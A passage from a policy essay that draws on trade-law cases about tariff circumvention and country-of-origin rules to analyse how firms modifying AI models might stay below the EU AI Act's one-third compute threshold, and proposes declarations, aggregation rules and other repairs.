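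The exporter could instead ship the lamps without their shades and have a Vietnamese workshop screw the shades on. If that isn't a substantial transformation, the lamps are still Chinese and the declaration of Vietnamese origin is false. If the workshop did slightly more, the lamps' origin could be uncertain and the exporter could be acting in good faith. The exporter could also build a Vietnamese factory that makes lamps from sheet metal and glass. Those lamps are normally Vietnamese, even if the tariff was the only reason for building the factory. Redesigning a product to fit a more convenient tariff heading is usually lawful too, provided the importer describes the goods truthfully.

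Governments often fail to distinguish between these practices. The White House's *The Great Transshipment Scam* (2026) names more than 40 countries with a raised risk of illegal transshipment, including Canada, Japan and the whole European Union. It separates places that mainly change paperwork from places that do light assembly, because investigators need different evidence for each. They examine container routes, invoices and time spent in warehouses to detect paperwork changes, and they check whether a factory has the machines and workers to make what it exports to assess assembly. But the report also counts Chinese ownership or financing as a sign that goods are "China-linked", which would cover a Chinese company's genuine lamp factory in Vietnam. Arnold & Porter's *White House Transshipment Report Signals Increased Scrutiny of Country-of-Origin Claims* (2026) objects that some of this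 rhetoric blurs the distinction between lawful relocation and false claims of origin. Ang (2026) reports that China has rejected the accusations.

### The screwdriver plants

In the 1980s, the European Communities charged anti-dumping duties on Japanese products including electronic typewriters, weighing scales, hydraulic excavators, photocopiers and ball bearings (Raghavan, 1990, *EEC Levies on "Screw-Driver" Plants Held GATT Illegal*). Some Japanese manufacturers then assembled their products in Europe from parts made largely in Japan. They owed no duty because they were not importing finished products. European officials called these factories "screwdriver" plants.

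A regulation of June 1987 extended the duties to products that such plants assembled. It applied if the plant was linked to a manufacturer already subject to the duty, assembly had started or grown substantially after the anti-dumping investigation opened, and the parts from the exporting country were worth at least 50% more than all other parts. Parts worth $60 from Japan and $40 from elsewhere would just meet the last condition. SUNS (1988), a trade news service, reported that the European Commission dropped the duties on some products after the manufacturers promised to use 40% European parts.

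Japan complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that governed world trade before the World Trade Organization. In March 1990 a GATT panel ruled against the Community. The panel treated the duties as internal taxes because they fell on goods made inside the Community, and it found that they discriminated against products with imported parts. The Community had invoked an exception for measures needed to secure compliance with laws, in this case its anti-dumping law. The panel replied that the exception covered only the enforcement of obligations, and that a company assembling typewriters in Europe had not broken any. The Community asked the panel to reconsider, but the panel declined, according to GATT's *EEC Comments on the Panel Report* (1990).

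The Community rewrote its rule in 1994, and the EU still uses the main tests. Assembly in the EU or a third country can count as circumvention if parts from the country subject to the duty make up at least 60% of the total value of parts, unless the work done on those parts adds more than 25% of the manufacturing cost. Officials must also find that the operation began or grew around the time of the investigation, that it undermines the duty, and that dumping continues. The extended duty now falls on imports, including imported parts, so it does not tax European production.

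Suppose a plant assembles a photocopier from $80 of parts, $56 of them from the country subject to the duty, and does $20 of work. That country's share of the parts is 70%, which is over the limit, and the work is only 20% of the $100 manufacturing cost, so the EU can extend the duty. If the plant does $30 of work instead, the work is 27% of $110 and the EU can't extend the duty. The plant could also avoid the duty by buying more of its parts from other countries. Both options require it to change its production or sourcing, not just its paperwork.

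### Solar panels finished in South-East Asia

American anti-dumping law has a similar provision, but without fixed percentages. The Department of Commerce can extend duties to goods finished in a third country if the finishing is "minor or insignificant". It considers the investment, research and development, production process and size of the facilities there, and the share of the value added. It also considers changes in trade patterns and links between the companies.

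The United States had charged anti-dumping and anti-subsidy duties on Chinese solar cells and panels since 2012. As Kilpatrick Townsend's *Final Ruling* describes, the Commerce Department opened an inquiry on 1 April 2022 into panels from Cambodia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam, at the request of Auxin Solar, an American manufacturer. On 18 August 2023 it found that companies were using all four countries to circumvent the duties. Some of the factories did much more than simple assembly, making cells from Chinese wafers. Commerce normally assigns a panel to the country that made its cells, so a panel could be Thai under the usual rule and still be subject to the duties on Chinese panels.

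The finding covered whole countries, except for companies that Commerce had investigated and cleared. Other producers could avoid the duties only by certifying that their goods met set conditions, according to JD Supra. Under one of these conditions, a panel with Chinese wafers could still qualify if no more than two of six other listed inputs, such as glass and aluminium frames, came from China.

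Akin Gump's *Commerce Reaches Final Affirmative Circumvention Findings for Solar Products* reports that one company, NE Solar, lost its preliminary clearance because Commerce could not verify its submissions. Because NE Solar had claimed an exception, it had to support its account with verifiable records, and Commerce did not need to prove the account false.

The duties could first be collected 26 months after the inquiry began. International Trade Insights' *Commerce Issues Final Determination on Circumvention of Solar Cells and Modules* (2023) explains that a presidential proclamation had suspended collection until June 2024, on condition that buyers used the panels within six months of the suspension ending. The government wanted the panels for its energy policy.

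### Harley-Davidson's Thai motorcycles

In June 2018 the EU put an extra 25% duty on American motorcycles in retaliation for American tariffs on steel and aluminium. Within days, Harley-Davidson told investors that the duty would add about $2,200 to the cost of an average motorcycle exported to the EU, and that it would move production for the EU market out of the United States to avoid it. It chose a plant in Thailand, and Belgian customs confirmed in binding rulings that the motorcycles would be of Thai origin.

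The European Commission ordered Belgium to revoke the rulings on 31 March 2021, according to Chambers' *No circumvention of EU tariffs by relocating production*. It relied on Article 33 of an EU customs regulation, under which processing is not "economically justified" if the available facts show that its purpose was to avoid measures such as additional duties. As EY (2024) explains, such processing does not confer origin, so the motorcycles could still face the EU's additional duty on American motorcycles, depending on where their materials came from.

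According to Mayer Brown (2024), Harley-Davidson argued that it had moved production for broader efficiency reasons. The General Court rejected its challenge on 1 March 2023, and the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal on 21 November 2024. The courts had to decide whether avoiding the duty was the main purpose of the move, which Cassidy Levy Kent's *EU Customs Origin Rules Tighten* (2024) calls the "primary or dominant purpose". A company that moves soon after a new duty has to show that it had another main reason, and Harley-Davidson's statement to investors made that very difficult.

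This goes further than the screwdriver rule. The European Commission did not have to show that the Thai plant did little work, because the reason for the move was enough. The American court in Cyber Power, by contrast, had seen a move out of China as what US tariffs were meant to encourage. The EU's approach makes it harder to deliberately avoid a duty, but a company with an ordinary factory may now have to defend its reasons for an investment years after making it.

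### American penalties in 2026

In an order of 31 July, the White House (2025) set a 40% duty on goods that customs found had been transshipped, or routed through another country, to evade the new country-specific tariffs. This duty replaced the ordinary country rate. Other penalties also applied, and customs could not reduce them even where the law would otherwise have let it. Every six months, officials had to publish a list of countries and facilities used for circumvention.

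The 40% duty no longer applies. It was imposed under emergency powers that the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 do not authorise tariffs. The White House's *Ending Certain Tariff Actions* (2026) ended the duties imposed under those powers. It does not mention transshipment, but the 40% rate was introduced by an amendment to one of the orders whose duties it ended. White & Case's *United States terminates IEEPA-based tariffs following supreme court decision* says customs stopped collecting the duties on 24 February.

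Importers still have a reason to misstate origin because tariffs differ between countries. In July 2026 the government replaced a temporary 10% levy with new double-digit tariffs on dozens of trading partners, according to WTOP News' *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (2026). Customs can still penalize fraud by up to the full domestic value of the goods. Under the Enforce and Protect Act, it can also investigate importers suspected of evading anti-dumping duties.

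In June 2026 the White House's *Strengthening Customs Enforcement* (2026) ordered customs to carry out more audits, collect more information about ownership and supply chains, and stop reducing most penalties below half the amount first assessed. Morrison Foerster's *New Executive Order Signals Broad Customs Enforcement Overhaul* (2026) notes that the order does not itself change the legal standards. Shapiro's *Executive Order 14411 and Strengthening Customs Enforcement* (2026) reports that by mid-October some measures already affected importer registrations and customs filings, while officials were still considering the wider supply-chain disclosures.

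### What a change in trade can prove

Investigators often start by comparing trade before and after a duty. The White House Council of Economic Advisers looked for products that met four conditions: the United States had put a tariff on the Chinese version in 2018, China's share of American imports had fallen, its share of a third country's imports had risen, and that country's share of American imports had risen. The Council estimated potential transshipment in 2025 at $34 billion to $90 billion, depending on how it valued the trade.

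A new factory can produce the same pattern, for example by importing Chinese parts that share a product code with its finished goods. The Department of Commerce therefore used a stricter check that counted goods only when the same local region imported a product from China and exported an exactly matching one to the United States in the same quarter. It still counted about $67 billion in 2025 through Mexico, India and Vietnam alone. But even this match cannot show that the exported goods were the same ones that had been imported.

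The White House also cites estimates of $40 billion from Goldman Sachs and $303 billion from the supply-chain firm Altana, and it acknowledges that some of the shift in trade is legitimate. *Transshipment Crackdowns Won't Fix the U.S.-China Trade Imbalance* (Grant-Chapman, 2026), from the think tank CSIS, disputes the White House's diagnosis and points to real changes in supply chains and persistent structural problems. Estimates that differ more than sevenfold can help in choosing whom to audit, but they are nearly useless for deciding who broke the law.

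The AI Office could use the same kind of comparison. If modifiers reported how much compute they had added, the office could check whether an unusual number of them stopped just short of one third. Suppose 20 firms reported ratios between 28% and 33% and only two reported ratios between 33% and 38%. Some of the 20 might have hidden part of their training, while others might have lawfully trained less. The cluster would therefore justify only a request for their records.

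The office cannot draw this graph now, because firms below the one-third threshold report nothing and nobody collected the figures before the rule existed. There may also be too few large modifications for a cluster to be meaningful. The office could start by asking everyone who adds more than 10% of the original model's compute to report their ratio.

### Repairs for model thresholds

No company is publicly known to have rearranged its training to escape the one-third rule, which the European Commission could not enforce until August 2026. Most of the weaknesses below are predictions based on the wording of the AI rules and on what traders did under origin rules.

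| Weakness | Repair from trade law | Evidence a regulator would need | Documented for AI models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related firms or stages split the work | Add up related steps, unless there is another reason for the split | Ownership, contracts, payments for chips, history of the intermediate model | No |
| The modifier overstates the original's compute | Require a supplier's declaration | Parameters, training tokens and the original developer's signed figure | No, but many developers keep the figure secret |
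| Training moves into categories that don't count | Extend the count to the new route | Chip records sorted by task, and data-generation logs | No, but the exclusions are in the published rules |
| The modifier hides or misnames the base model | Require declarations and audit them | The base model's file, the modified weights and download records | Cursor did not name Kimi at launch, but there is no sign that it was avoiding provider duties |

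The Community lost the screwdriver case partly because the companies had broken no obligation. Similarly, a firm that arranges its training to stay below the one-third figure has not, by that alone, broken the AI Act, because the figure is only guidance. The European Commission would be in a stronger position arguing that the finished model is significantly different from the original, or asking legislators to add a rule against splitting to the Act. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, already forbids companies to split up their services to stay below its size thresholds.

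A rule for models could add together all the training that companies do on the same original model if they are under common control or working to a common plan. If two subsidiaries each add 30% of the original's compute, the total is 60% and their parent becomes the provider. This is narrower than adding up every modification in a chain, because companies without such a link are counted separately and take on no duties for work they had no part in.

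Companies can hide a common plan, but training leaves payment records. The regulator would ask who paid for the chips, who chose the data and who gave the orders. It could also ask what happened to the intermediate model. Exiger, one of the firms whose estimates the White House used, treats goods leaving a country within 90 days as a sign that no real manufacturing took place there. A model that existed for a week between two training runs, and that nobody outside the group ever used, would raise a similar suspicion. Ninety days would be far too long a limit for AI, because unrelated developers can build on one another's models within hours of release.

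A regulator could apply the Harley-Davidson question to a firm that divided its training between two companies, by asking why it would have done so without the threshold. For example, a hospital might have had to do the final stage itself because it couldn't share patients' records. If the firm has no such explanation, the regulator should treat the two stages as one.

Regulators should not consider motive when they measure the amount of training. A firm that planned to use 40% of the original model's compute but stopped at 32% because of the threshold has avoided a duty on purpose. But if the regulator disregarded the cut for that reason, it would be counting training that never happened. If the smaller run still changed the model significantly, the general standard applies regardless of motive.

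A modifier can lower its ratio by overstating how much compute the original model took to train. The 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples took 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, so a modifier that adds 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP has used 38% of the original's compute. If it overestimates the original's compute by 30%, which is within the error the European Commission allows, the ratio falls to 29% and the duties no longer apply.

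The obvious fix is for the original developer to sign a figure for the model's training compute and publish it with the weights, like the certificates that exporters collect from their suppliers. A modifier who relied on the figure in good faith would be protected if it later proved wrong. Without a signed figure, the modifier would have to show its own estimate and sources, or use the fallback thresholds that the Commission already provides.

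The original developer might also exaggerate its training compute to attract companies that want to do a lot of further training without becoming providers. But declaring more than 10^25 FLOP would subject it to the duties for systemic risk. A regulator can also check the claim against the number of parameters and training tokens, much as customs compares a factory's exports with its capacity.

**Uncounted training.** Every exclusion from the compute count gives a firm a reason to label its work as the excluded kind. A firm could call training runs "research", or publish its synthetic data so that the compute used to generate it no longer counts. To catch mislabelling, the regulator could ask a large modifier to account for all the chip-hours on a project, including those it left out of the count. If the firm's chips ran for 200,000 hours and it counted 100,000, it should be able to explain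 what the rest were for. Job names would prove little, but any job that changed the released model's weights is training, regardless of how the firm labelled it.

Published synthetic data is different, because the developer would be using the exclusion exactly as written. The Commission would have to change the rule, for instance by counting any data that a developer generated for its own model, published or not. As in the solar case, the new rule could cover the whole category and let firms certify that they fell outside it, so the Commission would not have to wait for proof against each company. The drawback is that solar producers that nobody had accused had to certify too.

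Hiding the base model can increase a firm's duties under the one-third rule. A firm that claims to have trained its model from scratch is the provider of the entire model if the model is large enough to count as general-purpose. A firm trying to avoid the duties would do better to admit that it modified a model but falsely name one with a larger training budget.

Under a cumulative rule the incentive is reversed, so a regulator should expect firms to conceal the base model. Suppose a firm adds 4 × 10^25 operations to a model that took 7 × 10^25 to train. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the firm a frontier developer on the inherited reading of California's SB 53. If the firm conceals the base, it appears to have used only 4 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold.

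A short declaration would help with all of these problems. It would need to state

- the base model, with a digital fingerprint of the exact file;
- the compute added, and how the modifier calculated it;
- any compute left out, and why;
- who controlled and paid for the training.

A digital fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A regulator can use it to confirm which version of a model a modifier is referring to, but a dishonest modifier can still give the fingerprint of a model it never used. To detect this, the regulator would need the weights and the ancestry tests that researchers are developing.

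The main benefit of a signed declaration is that the regulator has to prove only that a statement was false, which is easier than proving why a company organised its training in a certain way. NE Solar's experience suggests a further rule, under which a firm that claims to be below the threshold but can't support the claim would lose the benefit of it. This rule should apply to records the firm was required to keep, not to facts that only the original developer knows.

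EU law may not yet allow all this. The AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, and a modifier below the threshold would reply that it is not a provider. Customs law avoids this problem by requiring everyone who brings in goods to file a declaration, whatever customs duty they owe. The requirement to declare a large modification would likewise have to apply before anyone decided who the provider was.

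### Objections

The rule against splitting and the power to extend a count could make a company liable for conduct that was lawful at the time. This objection has some force. Harley-Davidson had official rulings that its motorcycles originated in Thailand and lost them after it had moved production. A modifier in that position would be worse off in one respect, because it couldn't retroactively document decisions that nobody recorded or withdraw weights that others had already downloaded.

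Regulators can avoid most of this by changing the count only for training that starts after they announce the change. For models already on the market, they could require steps that are still possible, such as testing the current version and warning its users, without fining the modifier for past conduct. A firm that lied in a declaration does not deserve this protection, because it knew the facts at the time. But the suspension of the solar duties shows the risk of being too generous. If regulators allowed two years' grace, most modified models would be obsolete before the new rule applied to them.

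Open-source developers would object that records and certificates would discourage people who share their work for free. A student who merges three models on a laptop won't hire a lawyer to find out whether a form is necessary, and may stop publishing instead. If the original developer provided no compute figure, the student can't produce one. The country-wide solar finding shows how a rule aimed at some companies can create paperwork for all of them.

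A minimum size for modifications would address most of this. If the declaration applied only to modifiers who added more than 1% of the original's compute, the threshold for the 7-billion-parameter model would be about 3,500 chip-hours, or $7,000 at $2 an hour. Few hobbyists would reach it. Smaller modifiers could instead name the base model on the page where they share their files, as many already do. Changes that remove safeguards with little compute would still need the separate rule that Williams and colleagues propose.

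Intent is the hardest part to establish. Harley-Davidson had explained its motive in writing, but after the judgment any well-advised company will be more careful. Most decisions also have several motives. A developer might split a training run because a second company had spare chips, the partners wanted to share the cost, and its lawyers liked the result. A large firm could document business reasons for almost any arrangement, while a small one might have made the same decision in a conversation and have no record of its reasons.

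This is a good reason to use intent sparingly. The EU's 60% and 25% tests depend on invoices and costs, and an equivalent for models would be common control plus a combined total above one third. Firms that met both conditions would count as one modifier unless they could show an independent reason for the split. The regulator would need to examine motives only in the few cases where someone raised them, and the burden of proof would fall on the firms, which know why they split the work.

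### Whether evasion would pay

A tariff is due on every unit, so at $2,200 a motorcycle, Harley-Davidson would save $22 million for every 10,000 motorcycles it shipped free of the duty. The White House uses gaps of 25 to 45 percentage points between the Chinese tariff and the rate on other routes. With gaps that size, rerouting $1 billion of goods to avoid the Chinese tariff could save $250 million to $450 million. Savings on that scale can pay for factories, warehouses and many lawyers.

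A provider's duties cost about the same however many people use the model. If the documentation, copyright policy and training summary cost $100,000, a provider with a million customers would spend ten cents on each. The same $100,000 would be a noticeable expense for a modifier that had spent about $236,000 on chips to reach one third of the 7-billion-parameter model's compute. But the modifier would save little by setting up a second company, dividing the training and hiding the arrangement from a regulator that can impose fines far larger than the saving.

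If the tests, security and incident reporting required for a model with systemic risk cost $5 million a year, staying below the threshold could save a firm more than it spent on the modification. The duties also apply again to each new model, so a firm that releases one every few months might bear the expense several times. The training summary may cost a firm more as its sales grow, because it could help copyright holders decide whom to sue. Large companies modifying very capable models, and companies with something to hide about their data, therefore probably have the strongest motives for circumvention.

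Evasion is also cheaper for models than for goods. Harley-Davidson needed a factory in Thailand, whereas a company can split a training run using a contract and two sets of invoices. Most companies may not bother even with that, since the simplest way to avoid the duties is to say nothing. Changing the formula would not affect a firm that has never applied it.

American customs collects declarations from every importer and still finds many errors. In the first 526 days of the second Trump administration, it flagged problems in 323,677 shipments it had already released, up from 93,744 in the previous 526 days. Part of the increase must reflect new tariffs and closer checks, and the figures include every kind of discrepancy, not just false origin. The AI Office has no comparable declarations to search. It would probably find more missing providers by checking popular modified models against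 the list of companies that have published a training summary than by investigating how developers divided up their compute.
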